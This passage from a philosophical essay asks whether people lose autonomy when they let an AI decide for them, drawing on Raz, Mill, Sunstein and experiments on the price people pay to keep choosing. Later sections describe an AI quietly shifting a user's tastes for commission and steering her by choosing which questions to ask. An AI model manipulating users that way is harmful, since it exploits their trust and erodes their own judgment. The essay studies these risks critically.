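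The economist in the joke dislikes the method, but she wouldn't be losing a choice, since she would write the list and do the sums herself. Bloom and Paul distinguish autonomy, which they take to mean making the decision oneself, from authenticity, which in big decisions involves imagining what each possible life would be like. They disagree about how much authenticity matters. Bloom thinks people would be comfortable relying on an AI's analysis if they made the final decision. Paul doubts this, because she thinks numbers can't capture what matters about a life, especially when a choice may change what the person cares about, as parenthood can.

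If Paul is right, the discomfort is a sign that the AI's numbers leave something out. That would be a reason to doubt that the AI chooses better, but it wouldn't give people a reason to choose for themselves when the AI does choose better.

### One battery and a whole life

Suppose Joan knows that her AI would choose better than she would. The table shows what each view seems to imply about letting it pick one battery and about letting it decide everything for the rest of her life.

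| View | One battery | A life of deferring |
|---|---|---|
| Hurka | A tiny loss, because she makes no refusals | A huge loss |
| Carter | No loss if she could still pick one herself | A large loss if she can't take decisions back |
| Raz | No real loss | A serious loss, especially if she had several good lives to choose from |
| Enoch | No real loss | A serious loss, but a big enough gain might outweigh it |
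| Wall | No real loss | A serious loss, even if she is content |
| Gerald Dworkin | A small saving of effort | A gain wherever choosing would cost more than it is worth |
| Conly | No loss | Little loss if she sets the goals and the AI achieves them |
| The debunker | No loss | No loss beyond Scanlon's three reasons |

On Wall's account, autonomy is a pattern of living, so one good decision to hand over all the others doesn't make a life autonomous. He discusses John Stuart Mill's remarks about Mormon women who freely entered polygamous marriages, which Mill regarded as a kind of slavery for women. Wall holds that these women chose their lives freely but didn't live autonomously, because autonomy requires continuing to make one's own decisions. He still allows for binding commitments, as long as people keep enough control over the rest of their lives.

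A life of deferring could involve a serious loss even if Joan loses nothing by deferring on any one occasion. Values often work this way. A father loses very little by missing one family dinner, but if he misses every dinner for ten years, he has missed much of his children's childhood.

In a footnote, Enoch compares the problem to the philosopher Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer. A man wears a device that runs a constant electric current through his body. Each week he can take $10,000 to turn it up permanently by an amount too small to feel. Each increase seems worth the money, but he ends up in agony and would gladly give all the money back. Joan could likewise make a series of sensible decisions to defer and end up having hardly any part in running her own life.

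Joan can't avoid this by trying to be autonomous in every decision. Enoch thinks that autonomy, like sleep, is often hard to get by trying for it, and that there is something fetishistic about making decisions merely to be autonomous. He tentatively suggests that autonomy over a whole life may give people a reason to act even if autonomy in a single decision doesn't. Joan could act on that reason by following a rough policy, such as making her own decisions about work and friends and letting the AI choose her batteries and phone tariffs.

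The battery test has no equivalent for a whole life, because nobody's life is entirely trivial, private and unexpressive. Pellegrino comes closest with three imaginary lives. Ludwig's family put him in front of a piano at five, and he became a superb pianist without ever considering another life. Franz came to the violin late, after years of doing nothing worthwhile, but he chose it out of love and became an acclaimed performer, though a less gifted one than Ludwig. Wolfgang freely moved from one failed enterprise to another and now leads a pointless life. Pellegrino ranks Franz's life first, Ludwig's second and Wolfgang's last.

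If that ranking is right, Joan would do better to let an AI run her life than to make a complete mess of it herself, but running it herself with slightly less success than the AI could be better still. The ranking wouldn't show that choosing has final value, though. Franz chose music because he loved it, so representative value may be enough to explain why his life seems better than Ludwig's.

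## What people give up to keep a decision

Joan wouldn't give up even a minute of battery life to pick her own battery. In experiments, many people have given up money to make choices that seem about as trivial. Economists call the amount they give up a control premium. It is useful evidence that people value choosing for its own sake only if experimenters can rule out other reasons for turning down help.

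### Betting on oneself

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) studied the right to choose a project when the choice also affected other people. They concluded that people value the right to decide for its own sake as well as for its results. But some participants may have liked having power over another person, and Joan loses no such power when an AI picks her sofa.

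Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, looked only at control over one's own earnings. They showed American students some questions from a quiz the students were about to take and others from a quiz a partner was about to take. The students estimated how likely each question was to be answered correctly, then chose between two bets. One paid $20 if the student answered a certain question correctly, and the other paid $20 if the partner answered a different one correctly. A student who gave herself a 60% chance and her partner 70% would, by her own estimates, give up $2 on average by betting on herself.

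To earn as much as possible by their own estimates, the students should have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time. They did so 64.9% of the time, and on average they were willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings from the bets. Students varied widely, however. In the 2012 working paper of the same title, the most common amount students would give up to bet on themselves was zero, only a little over a quarter were clearly willing to give up anything, and some preferred to bet on their partner. The share of bets on oneself was also lower in that version, at 59.9%, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

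These students controlled their earnings by answering a question, not by choosing between options. They may have wanted to earn the $20 themselves, which is a little different from people wanting to choose their own pension plan.

### Paying to guess

Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, came closer to Joan's situation, because the advisers in their experiment were computer algorithms and participants knew it. The experiment went as follows:

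1. Each participant made 120 choices between two coloured shapes. In half of them, the right shape won £10 and the wrong one won nothing. In the other half, the right shape cost nothing and the wrong one lost £10. The researchers asked participants to look for any rule that made some shapes better, but there wasn't one, so everyone was right half the time.
2. Participants then saw another 120 pairs. With each pair came a new algorithm, its success rate and its fee, and they either chose a shape themselves or let the algorithm choose. They didn't see the results.
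3. Afterwards, they estimated how often they had picked the right shape.
4. The researchers calculated how good an algorithm's offer had to be before each participant was as likely to accept it as to refuse.

When there was money to win, a participant's own guess was worth £5 on average. Half of the algorithms were worth more than that after their fee, so someone who cared only about money would have delegated half the time. The 50 participants in the analysis delegated only 29% of the time. They turned down 47% of the algorithms worth more than £5 and accepted 5% of the rest.

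On average, participants were equally willing to keep their own guess or use the algorithm when the algorithm's offer was worth £8.15, as much as a free algorithm that was right more than 80% of the time. They therefore wanted a premium of £3.15 over the value of their own guess to give it up. When they stood to lose money, the premium was £4.18. Participants thought they had been right about 57% of the time, and allowing for this overconfidence reduced the two premiums to £2.50 and £3.53.

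Participants' reluctance to delegate cost them only about 70p per choice compared with delegating perfectly, because many of the offers were bad or barely better than guessing. The larger figures above measure how good an offer people wanted before they would delegate.

### When both options are equally good

Someone who likes two options equally gains nothing from having a better chooser pick between them, so Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, first found two lotteries that each participant liked equally. One gave a 75% chance of 1,600 points and a 25% chance of 600. The other gave an even chance of 600 points or a bigger prize, and the software varied that prize over ten rounds to find the amount that made the participant indifferent between the two lotteries.

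Participants then faced the same two lotteries and decided whether to pick one themselves or let a stranger pick. Sometimes they had to pay to pick, and sometimes they received a bonus for it. The stranger earned the same whatever happened. Since participants liked both lotteries equally, they had no instrumental reason to pay for the choice.

On average, the 1,422 participants would give up 67 points to make the choice themselves, or 5% of what the first lottery was worth. About 54% would pay to choose, 19% would pay nothing either way, and 27% preferred to let the stranger choose even if that meant turning down a bonus. Those who wanted to choose would pay an average of 14% of the lottery's value, while those who preferred the stranger to choose would give up 9%. About half the participants had been highly consistent in the first ten rounds, and they paid slightly more than the rest, so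 the premium is unlikely to come from people who secretly preferred one lottery.

When the alternative was a coin toss instead of a stranger, the average price participants would pay to keep the decision fell by half, though 47% of them would still pay something. About half of the price therefore seems to depend on another person making the choice. It is hard to say which price people would pay to keep a decision from an AI, because an AI isn't a person but does compare the options before picking one, as the stranger would.

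The 67 points were worth less than 7p. Freundt and colleagues repeated the experiment in a Swiss laboratory with much higher stakes. The average price there was 43 points, which was not significantly different from 67, though the median participant would pay nothing. Those 43 points were worth more money than the original 67, which suggests that the price grows with the stakes, at least over a small range.

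### When the AI is better

In an earlier experiment, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024), in *Give Me a Choice*, took choices away from people and asked how they felt. Their 274 participants watched videos of a delivery drone and had seven seconds to pick an action when it got into trouble. Some could pick from six actions. For others, an AI greyed out all but four, two or one, always leaving the action that would save the drone. (The tenth and last video was an exception, because every action led to a crash.)

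People with only one action left made better decisions, but they felt less autonomous than everyone else and found the work less meaningful than people with two or six actions did. The groups did not differ significantly in how much fun they had. The gap in felt autonomy between people with one action and people with six was about 0.45 points on a seven-point scale after the first video, and it had roughly doubled by the ninth. Most of the harm seems to come from losing the last alternative, so an AI that gave Joan a shortlist of two might avoid most of it.

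Nobody in that experiment could pay to get the other actions back, so it didn't measure what people would give up for them. Later work lets participants decide how much to hand over. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played three bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. Players could use an AI that bargains better than people do, and its role changed from game to game. As an "Advisor" it suggested offers, as a "Coach" it commented on the player's own offers, and as a "Delegate" it made offers for the player. On every turn, players decided in private whether to use it.

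The Advisor was the favourite of 44% of participants and the Delegate of only 19%, but only the Delegate significantly increased groups' gains from trading. The AI's offers created more value than the players' own in all three games, but players with an Advisor or a Coach often changed or ignored them. These results fit the idea that people like to overrule an AI but can't tell when they should.

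Only part of the difference can be counted as what players gave up to keep control. Delegates made offers that were good for everybody, and players who weren't using the AI gained 21.6% more when others delegated. So part of the loss from refusing to delegate fell on other people, and a selfish player had less reason to delegate than the group's results suggest. Players may also have preferred the Advisor because they doubted the AI was any good.

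The survey by Wheeler and colleagues, run from April to July 2026, covers more of everyday life, but its questions were hypothetical. Participants gave the AI the entire task in 15% of answers and none of it in 16%. Those who worried about losing fulfilment wanted to give the AI slightly less of the task.

Wheeler and colleagues also asked what people would pay to have the AI do the task, so the answers are prices for handing over a task rather than for keeping it. The median was $10 for a single use. People would pay nothing in 29% of cases, rising to 44% for mental health and emotional support. Someone who would pay nothing may value doing the task themselves, or may just think the AI would do it badly. People who would pay to hand over the work may still want to make the final decision. One participant wanted an AI to find times for appointments but to "ask for my approval before confirming."

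### Other reasons to refuse help

Overconfidence is the most obvious rival explanation for a control premium. Owens and colleagues addressed it well by asking students for a separate estimate on each question. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues asked only for one overall estimate, although participants saw each pair of shapes before deciding whether to delegate. A participant who thought she was right 57% of the time overall might have thought she was 75% likely to be right about a particular pair. Keeping that choice would then have been reasonable given her beliefs. Such confidence about particular pairs could explain why people turned down mediocre algorithms, but it less easily explains why they turned down excellent ones.

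Distrust is harder to rule out, because people can know a system's record without fully believing it. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports experiments in which people could delegate tasks such as correcting grammar and planning travel to an AI. Those who believed more strongly that the AI would be right were much more likely to delegate. But participants changed their beliefs only about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence.

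Participants in the experiment with shapes may have been just as cautious about the success rates they saw, since nobody asked whether they believed them. If they credited each algorithm with only half of its stated advantage over guessing, a free algorithm with a stated success rate of 81.5% would have seemed right about 66% of the time, and so been worth about £6.60. Participants thought their own guesses were worth about £5.70, so the premium would shrink from £2.50 to about 90p. This is only an illustration, but a fairly ordinary amount of doubt could account for most of the premium. Distrust can't explain the prices that Freundt and colleagues found, because a stranger who picked the "wrong" lottery would have done the participant no harm.

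People may also refuse help because they enjoy the task. That doesn't explain the results of Owens and colleagues, whose students had to answer all their quiz questions whichever bets they made. Enjoyment is a more plausible explanation in the shapes experiment, where participants who delegated had to look at a screen saying that the adviser was choosing. After a hundred of those screens, they may have found guessing less boring. In the lottery study, people lost the fun of picking whether a coin or a stranger decided for them. Enjoyment could therefore explain the half of the premium that remained with the coin, but not the half that disappeared.

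Fear of regret should usually make people more willing to delegate. If Joan is afraid of blaming herself for a bad choice, she has a reason to let somebody else make it, particularly when she might lose money. Yet participants in the experiment with shapes delegated no more often when they faced losses than when they faced gains. Perhaps some of them expected to regret delegating, thinking they would have got it right themselves. Regret may have mattered more to the 27% who avoided choosing between lotteries, though Freundt and colleagues point out that some of them may like leaving things to chance.

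### What a price can show

Once the experimenters have excluded all of this, the price someone pays to choose shows that she wants to, but not that she has a good reason to. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that "choosers can be losers, and knowingly so". Their evidence for "knowingly" is that participants' estimates of how well they had delegated were about right on average. That evidence isn't very strong, because a participant who correctly thinks she made the right decision three-quarters of the time may not realise that nearly all her mistakes were refusals to delegate. Whether she is a loser also depends on what choosing was worth to her. Owens and colleagues note that people are plainly worse off when they lose money through overconfidence, but it isn't clear that they are worse off when they spend it on something they want.

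The preference might also be a good habit that people carry into the wrong situation. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that people find choosing rewarding because it usually gets them what suits them and because they learn from the results. Both are good practical reasons in ordinary life, but neither applied when participants were guessing at random shapes without finding out whether they were right. Getting what suits them also wouldn't be a reason for people to choose for themselves if their AI reliably chose better.

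People who would pay little to keep a decision may still have a reason to make it themselves. Choices between shapes or lotteries express almost nothing about the chooser, so they are good for isolating the value people place on choosing itself but useless for measuring representative value, which depends on what a choice expresses. Someone who would pay nothing to pick her own lottery might still give up a great deal to pick her own husband.

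Joan could use these numbers only as a rough guide, even for her pension, where self-expression matters little. If she were like the average participant in the study with lotteries, and the amount she would give up to choose for herself grew with the stakes, she would give up about 5 of the 94 she could expect from letting the AI pick. That is more than the 2 she would expect to lose by choosing from its shortlist, but less than the 12 she would expect to lose by choosing alone. If she were one of the 27%, she would rather not choose at all.

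Experimenters could test whether participants stand by their choice to give up money to keep a decision by telling them how much they gave up and letting them decide again. Some would probably be embarrassed to learn that they had paid £3 to guess at shapes, and would delegate the next time. If others paid again, it would be harder to argue that they were making a mistake.

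## Choosing to let an AI decide

Someone who learned that she had paid £3 to guess at shapes might decide to let the algorithm pick from then on. She would then make fewer choices, but by her own choice. Joan does much the same if she puts her AI in charge of her pension, and it seems odd to say that she loses control of her life by deciding how to run part of it. But it would also be odd to say that she keeps control however much she hands over, because she could then give up every later decision and still count as running her own life.

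### Choices about choices

In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (2008, first published in 1988), Gerald Dworkin gives a well-known reason to think that people can give up decisions autonomously. He defines autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of one's higher-order values, rather than as making many choices. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* describes a similar view, on which people's desires are their own if they endorse them after critical reflection. Dworkin's example is Odysseus, who has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can't steer towards the Sirens, and orders them to ignore him when he begs to be untied. He temporarily loses his freedom of movement, but he arranged this himself for his own reasons. Dworkin also requires that manipulation or anything else hasn't undermined the person's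 reflection.

Odysseus made a second-order choice, which is a choice about how to make other choices or who should make them. In *Second-Order Decisions*, Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1998) study the strategies people adopt beforehand to avoid ordinary decisions or make them easier. They think rational people try to minimise the burden of making decisions plus the harm from getting them wrong. The burden of deciding includes time, money, boredom, anxiety and the prospect of regret. The table applies four of their eight strategies to Joan's furniture.

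| Strategy | Joan's version | Thinking beforehand | Thinking at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Never buy furniture on credit | A lot | Little |
| Presumption | Buy second-hand unless there is a strong reason not to | A lot | Little |
| Small steps | Rent a sofa for three months before buying one | Little | Little |
| Delegation | Let someone else pick | Little | A lot, but someone else does it |

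A rule gives a bad answer in cases its author didn't foresee, such as a shop that offers free credit and a discount for using it. A presumption allows exceptions in such cases, and Joan can act on it without first checking whether she is facing one.

Delegating to an AI burdens other people much less than delegating to a person. A friend who furnished Joan's flat would lose several weekends. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit worry about delegators who are unfair to their delegates, such as a parent who leaves their spouse to deal alone with their child's alcohol problem. A parent who left the problem to an AI wouldn't burden their spouse. They would still be failing their child, though, so the burden on others isn't the only objection to some delegations.

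Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit acknowledge that people often think they should face a decision themselves even if another strategy would produce a better result. But Joan can't work out when this belief is right by weighing effort against mistakes.

### When to follow an authority

Joseph Raz's theory of authority gives a more definite answer. Raz was mainly interested in governments and others who claim a right to give orders, and he returned to the theory in *The Problem of Authority* (2006). Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions that an authority has to meet:

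1. The person would act better on the reasons she already has if she tried to follow the authority than if she didn't. Raz calls this the normal justification thesis.
2. In the matter at hand, acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself.
3. The authority bases its directives on the reasons that already apply to the person.

Joan's AI easily meets the first condition for pensions, since it finds the best plan 90% of the time and she finds it 70% of the time. The third condition excludes a system that ranks plans by the commission they pay, even if it happens to rank the best plan first.

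Raz also thinks that a person should let a legitimate directive replace her own weighing of the reasons, rather than treat it as one more reason to weigh. This can make sense even though it sounds servile, as Joan's pension shows. Unless Joan can tell when her own pick is better, she gets the benefit of a better chooser only if she stops reconsidering the choice.

According to Raz, someone who follows an authority in this way keeps her "ultimate self-reliance", because her own judgment told her to follow it. Kirby points out that this is true only if she has good grounds for thinking that the authority meets the conditions. Suppose two pension apps look the same, but one is excellent and the other sells whatever pays its owners most. Joan picks the excellent one because she likes its logo. She will get a good pension through luck rather than her own judgment. Raz wrote in 2006 that people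 must be able to know, through an inquiry suited to the importance of the matter, whether an authority is legitimate, but Kirby finds that other parts of Raz's work suggest otherwise.

On Raz's theory, Joan's consent makes little difference. It can make an authority legitimate only if that authority already almost meets the conditions. She is entitled to put a bad AI in charge of her pension, just as she could ask an incompetent brother to manage it, but her consent wouldn't give her a good reason to follow its advice.

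The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that a financial expert doesn't acquire a right to give someone orders just because obeying would make that person richer. This seems correct, and Ursula could make the same point about Tina. But the thesis can still help Joan decide for herself whom to follow, even if it gives her employer no right to make her follow anyone.

### What the exception lets back in

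Raz's second condition exempts matters that people have reason to decide for themselves, even if they would decide less well. As Kirby explains it, its main purpose is to protect autonomy. People partly create what is valuable in their own lives by taking on projects, commitments and relationships, and they can't do this if somebody else makes all their decisions.

Scanlon's reasons help identify which matters fall under this exception. A husband buying his wife a bowl has a reason to choose it himself, even if an AI knows her taste better, because he wants the present to show his own thought about her. If he only wanted her to like the bowl, he should follow the AI. Symbolic value can also give people a reason to choose for themselves. Suppose a hospital's staff have begun to talk to an elderly patient's son instead of to her. She may want to make her own decision about a minor operation,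 even if her son would make a slightly better one, because deferring to him would confirm what the staff already think of her.

One could count these among the reasons the person already has. The AI would then fail the first condition, and Raz wouldn't need an exception. The husband should do the same thing either way. But keeping the exception separate is useful, because a company will probably test its AI on how much wives like the presents, and an AI could do very well on that test without giving the husband what he wanted.

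### A pension, a wardrobe and a vow

When Joan delegates a decision to a better chooser, she can expect better results. If she can take back control of the decision, she also keeps her standing in how other people treat her, because on Walker's view an opportunity counts even if it isn't used. Her instruction, rather than the thing chosen, now expresses what the decision expresses, which works well for some decisions and badly for others.

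Letting an AI decide works well for Joan's pension. She tells it that she won't invest in tobacco and that she wants to stop working at 62, even if that means a smaller income. A pension could reflect little else about her, so she would add very little by picking the index fund herself. If she can also switch funds whenever she likes, she gives up almost nothing by letting the AI choose.

Joan's wardrobe is harder to delegate. Suppose she writes that she wants pockets in everything, never wears beige, and would rather look odd than expensive. The AI buys clothes to match and lays out an outfit every morning. Her friends would probably recognise her in the result. Being dressed by someone else needn't be humiliating either, since nobody thought less of rich men for having valets. But clothes can also express how a person feels that day, and instructions written in January don't cover the morning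 of a friend's funeral in June. Joan could explain to the AI why today calls for the green coat, but then she would be choosing the coat herself. She would do better to wear what the AI lays out unless she feels like wearing something else.

Delegation fails almost completely for a wedding vow. A groom might tell his AI to promise whatever will make the bride happiest, then repeat what he hears through an earpiece. He might promise to move to her home town before he had thought about it. His instruction expresses a wish to please her, but it doesn't commit him to anything in particular. Soldiers who marry by proxy have someone else speak for them at the ceremony, but they know what they are agreeing to. A groom can therefore delegate the wording, and even the speaking, but he has to decide what to promise. The right to change her mind protects Joan when she delegates her pension, but it wouldn't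 help the groom, because a vow he could cancel whenever he liked would hardly be a vow.

Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* describes a similar move from making decisions to giving instructions. When an autopilot flies a plane, the pilot has less autonomy in the moment, but people regain some by setting the rules and supervising the system. It also raises the question of whether this is enough, because people learn to deliberate by deliberating. The same problem applies to giving instructions, which also takes experience of making choices. Joan can write five pages about lighting because she has spent years in badly lit rooms and changed the bulbs. Someone who had let an AI furnish every home she had lived in might only be able to give vague instructions, such as asking for a "cosy" room.

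### Four conditions

Joan's agreement alone doesn't make handing over a decision an exercise of autonomy. She should also understand what she is handing over, limit how much of her life the arrangement covers, be able to take the decision back, and review the arrangement from time to time.

Someone who lets an AI decide doesn't need to understand how it works, any more than she needs to know how aspirin works. But she should know what it will decide, whose interests it serves and roughly when it goes wrong. The last of these is the hardest to know. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, compare AI systems with MRI scanners. Radiologists can see when a patient isn't holding their breath, and they pause the scan because they know the image will be inaccurate. AI systems rarely give their users such clear signs. NarxCare, for example, estimates whether patients who ask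 for opioids may be addicted to them. It uses their history of buying medicines, which can include painkillers for their pets. A patient who knew this could explain that some of the medicines were for her dog. Buijsman and colleagues suggest warning users when a case is unlike the data the AI learned from, though they admit there is little evidence yet on how well such warnings work.

NarxCare also shows how a formal right to overrule an AI can be of little practical use. Doctors are free to prescribe more than it advises, but those who do may get a reputation as overprescribers, lose their licence or face prosecution. Joan could be in a similar position if leaving the AI's pension plan cost her a quarter of her savings, or if she had lost the skill to manage without the AI. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit suggest that a delegate may behave well because the delegator can end the arrangement.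 That is plausible for a friend or a small firm, but a company with ten million customers won't change its AI because Joan might leave.

It isn't always clear which of a person's decisions should count. Enoch imagines that he is deeply committed to a diet but is about to eat a fancy dessert, so his son takes it away. Enoch's life now fits his commitments better, but he no longer has the final say. Suppose he had asked his son before dinner to do this. The son would then be carrying out his father's own second-order choice, like the crew who tied up Odysseus, but it would still be strange if Enoch could never cancel the arrangement. A reasonable compromise is to let him cancel it, starting the next day. Joan could likewise agree to give her AI a week's notice before taking back control of her pension, which would stop her from selling everything on a bad day in the markets.

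She needs to review the arrangement because it can become a bad one even if the AI's behavior doesn't change. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, gives an example from before AI. For much of the twentieth century, many employees could expect a pension based on their final salary, so it was sensible to take what their employer gave them without much thought. After pension reforms, the same habit served them badly. Koralus adds that index funds, today's usual default, might also become a poor choice if privately owned AI companies came to dominate the economy.

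Checking the AI's results won't always tell Joan much. Suppose her AI finds the best plan only 70% of the time, no more often than she does. It would have about a 15% chance of getting at least nine out of ten decisions right. If she makes one pension decision a year, she could easily mistake this AI for the better one after a decade, and it might take her much longer to find out which plans were best. She would need the AI's record with thousands of other customers. If the AI were choosing her clothes, a few weeks of her own experience would be enough.

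### A slave and a follower

John Stuart Mill's argument in *On Liberty* against letting people sell themselves into slavery is a good test of these conditions. Mill says we normally respect a man's voluntary choices for the sake of his liberty. But a man who sells himself gives up all future use of it, which defeats the reason for respecting his choice. Mill concludes that the principle of freedom can't require us to let him do so.

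A man who sells himself into slavery might understand the contract perfectly. The contract is wrong because it covers his whole life and never ends, which also makes any review pointless. But a patient under general anaesthetic can't change her mind for three hours, while a surgeon does things to her that nobody else may do, and we don't regard this as slavery. The conditions seem to partly make up for one another. The less a delegation covers and the sooner it ends, the less it matters that the person can't get out partway through. Mill allowed for something like this himself, since he thought that perhaps only contracts about money should leave people no way out at all. He might therefore let Joan lock up her pension for ten years, but not her choice of jobs.

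Mill was discussing which contracts the law should enforce. He didn't show that choosing slavery autonomously is impossible. Dworkin's account allows for an autonomous slave, because for him autonomy depends on how people reflect on their desires and not on how independent a life they want.

The other test case is Tom, who has sold nothing. He asks a chatbot what to have for lunch, what to write to his sister and whether to leave his girlfriend, and he always does what it suggests. He knows the kinds of mistakes it makes, can stop at any time, and considers once a year whether to continue. He is happier than he used to be, and he meets every condition except limited scope.

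Many of us would say that a monk's life is his own even if he obeys his abbot in most things, so the demand for limited scope may just be a prejudice in favour of independent people. But the monk values obedience itself, as part of his worship. His order has a written rule that limits what the abbot can ask of him, and he took a small step first, by spending a trial period as a novice before he committed himself. Tom obeys a chatbot only because he thinks it will get him good lunches and a good relationship with his sister. That makes sense for lunch, but the messages to his sister fall under Raz's exception, because part of their point is that they come from him.

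Philosophers would disagree about how much Tom has lost. Wall thinks an autonomous life requires a person to keep making decisions, and Tom has stopped. Enoch mentions Valdman, who denies that having the final say has any value. On that view, Tom may lose nothing as long as the chatbot keeps his life in line with his commitments. But this assumes the commitments are still his after ten years of following the chatbot, and he also asks the chatbot whether to keep using it.

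### When a person's standards become the system's

Joan's yearly review has the same weakness, though she asks nobody else what to think. Suppose she approves of the AI's choices every January, but those choices have gradually changed what she likes. By the tenth year she is judging the AI by standards she got from it, so her approval proves little. Koralus warns that people who use AI for most of their decisions may let it shape their criteria for making choices, including whether to keep using it.

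Buijsman and colleagues argue that a change in someone's values is authentic only if she is able to notice it. Otherwise she can't ask whether it fits the rest of what she cares about. They describe an experiment by Jakesch and others in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society, using an AI that the researchers had slanted to one side. They were more likely than a control group to take the AI's side, both in their writing and in the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% noticed the slant when it matched their existing view, and only 30% when it didn't. In another experiment, by Vicente and Matute, people who classified medical images with a biased AI kept making the same kind of mistake as the AI after they stopped using it.

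These experiments show that an AI can influence people without their noticing. They don't show that an AI gradually changes people's values, because the researchers tested people soon after a short session. An opinion about social media is also rather shallow compared with what someone wants from her life. Buijsman and colleagues present the build-up over years as a hypothesis, and it hasn't yet been confirmed.

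A defender of AI could also reply that other people change our standards all the time. A woman may love opera only because her husband kept taking her to it, but we would still call her enjoyment her own. If this kind of influence meant that a taste wasn't our own, hardly anyone would have tastes of their own.

The test may be whether Joan would still accept a change in her taste if she knew how it came about. The wife knows about the opera tickets and is grateful for them. Suppose Joan has come to prefer grey sofas, then learns that the AI kept showing them to her because they earned its owners the highest commission. She would probably want her old taste back. But she has to apply this test with her present standards, and an AI that had influenced her enough might have left her happy with the explanation. She can get some protection from evidence the AI didn't shape, such as a description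 of her ideal room that she wrote before she started using it, or a friend who remembers how much she loved red velvet. A mismatch wouldn't prove manipulation, since tastes also change for good reasons, but she would know there was a change to explain.

### An AI that asks questions

Koralus wants AI to help people judge for themselves. He thinks life is becoming so complicated that people may be unable to act effectively without AI, but that if AI steers them, they will no longer govern themselves. He proposes an AI that behaves like a good philosophy tutor, who raises the important questions and is content if the student reaches a different conclusion.

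The idea rests on an account of what makes a judgment someone's own. Roughly, people aim for judgments that they would still hold after a suitable range of further questions. If a question helps them do this, their judgment is still their own, whoever asked it. In one of Koralus's examples, a man in a hurry orders fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and would have ordered the same after long thought. If the delivery app shows him a large banner with the most popular dish in his area, he may order that instead, for fear of missing out. The banner led him to a choice that he wouldn't stand by if he thought about it, even though nothing on it was false.

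Besides putting one pension plan at the top of Joan's list, an AI of this kind might ask whether she would still want that plan if she lost her job at 58. It could also help with drift by pointing out that she used to choose red but has chosen grey for the past six years, and asking whether she meant to change.

But whoever picks the questions can steer the answers. An AI that only asked Joan how she would feel if she missed a boom in technology shares could sell her a risky fund without lying. Koralus recognises this danger and says that the system must itself seek the truth, and that users should control their own systems and be able to use them in private. These are demanding requirements for a company that earns money when people buy things. Koralus also doesn't test the design he proposes. As an early sign that it is feasible, he cites an experiment in which conversations with an AI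 lastingly weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. But the researchers had told that AI to persuade people, which isn't what a good tutor does.

### Making people choose

Joan may not want to answer questions at all. Sunstein (2017), in *Forcing People To Choose Is Paternalistic*, argues that institutions override people's wishes when they force them to make choices they would rather not make. The article opens with a taxi driver asking a passenger which route to take to the airport. Many passengers hate the question, because the driver is supposed to know the way and almost certainly has GPS. Sunstein calls it a kind of mental tax. The burden of one question is small, but an AI that asked Joan about every lamp and light bulb would impose it on her all day.

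In an earlier abstract for the article, Sunstein treats asking people to choose as a mild form of paternalism that leaves them free, provided they can accept a default instead. Requiring them to choose is a stronger form that doesn't leave them free. A pension form that employees can't submit without picking a plan requires a choice in this way, and Koralus agrees that one could call it illiberal. By the same reasoning, a law against letting an AI pick people's pensions would be paternalistic if its purpose was to protect their autonomy, because it would prevent Joan from carrying out a decision she had made about her own life.

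This is a strong argument against forcing people to choose for their own good, but people are sometimes required to choose for other reasons. A registrar who insists that the groom make his own promise also protects the bride. The argument also relies on people's wish not to choose, and Tom may have that wish only because he has got used to the chatbot. That would be a reason to ask him now and then whether he still wants to leave everything to it, but not a reason to make him plan his own lunches.

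Koralus's AI doesn't have to exhaust people either. He accepts that nobody can consider every question, and that someone enjoying dinner with friends needn't wonder whether there's a better dinner elsewhere. The AI could ask Joan once which kinds of decision she wants to make herself. She could skip the question, but the AI would then need a default for each kind. It could reasonably pick her phone tariff without asking, but it should wait to be asked before writing to her sister.

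## Who bears the cost when someone declines better advice

If Joan's AI leaves some decisions to her, she will eventually make a bad one. Suppose she needs a knee operation. The hospital's AI compares two operations and recommends the one with a 10% risk of a serious infection. The other has a 20% risk and is no better for her in any other way. She chooses it, gets the infection, and needs months of treatment that she can't afford. People who defended her right to choose now have to say whether they should help pay for her treatment.

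In the Hong Kong lecture, Scanlon separates this question from the question of blame. Joan may have been foolish, but the question here is whether other people had already done enough for her by giving her the chance to avoid the infection. Scanlon also believes that a person's loss is never good in itself, so nobody can justify leaving her untreated by saying that she deserves it. They would have to show that treating her would be too great a burden on everyone else.

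### Option luck

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin) introduced a distinction that many people use to answer such questions. In "What Is Equality? Part 2" (1981), he defined option luck as how "deliberate and calculated gambles" turn out, and brute luck as how other risks turn out. A person has bad option luck if she loses by taking a risk that she should have anticipated and could have declined. An investor whose shares fall has bad option luck, while someone hit by an unexpected meteorite has bad brute luck.

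Luck egalitarians would compensate people for bad brute luck but not for bad option luck, as long as everyone had an equal opportunity to take the risk. On the strictest version of this view, other people should pay for Joan's operation, because her bad knee was brute luck, but she should pay to have the infection treated.

Anderson (1999), in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, objects that this abandons people who make mistakes. In her main example, an uninsured driver causes a crash by making an illegal turn, and the ambulance crew leave him to die when they learn he has no insurance. There are good practical reasons to rescue people first and argue about fault later, but suppose a court has already found him at fault while he is on a respirator. The strict version of the view, which Anderson attributes to Eric Rakowski, still gives him no claim of justice to further care. It would also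 let a post office turn away his guide dog if the crash had blinded him, while requiring it to admit the guide dogs of people born blind.

If people had to bear the full consequences of their choices, sensible people would lose out too. Firefighters and miners choose dangerous jobs, and people in San Francisco choose to live near a fault line. A family might drop some of its insurance to pay for food. Most luck egalitarians don't want to leave people destitute, so they propose compulsory insurance, which Anderson finds insulting.

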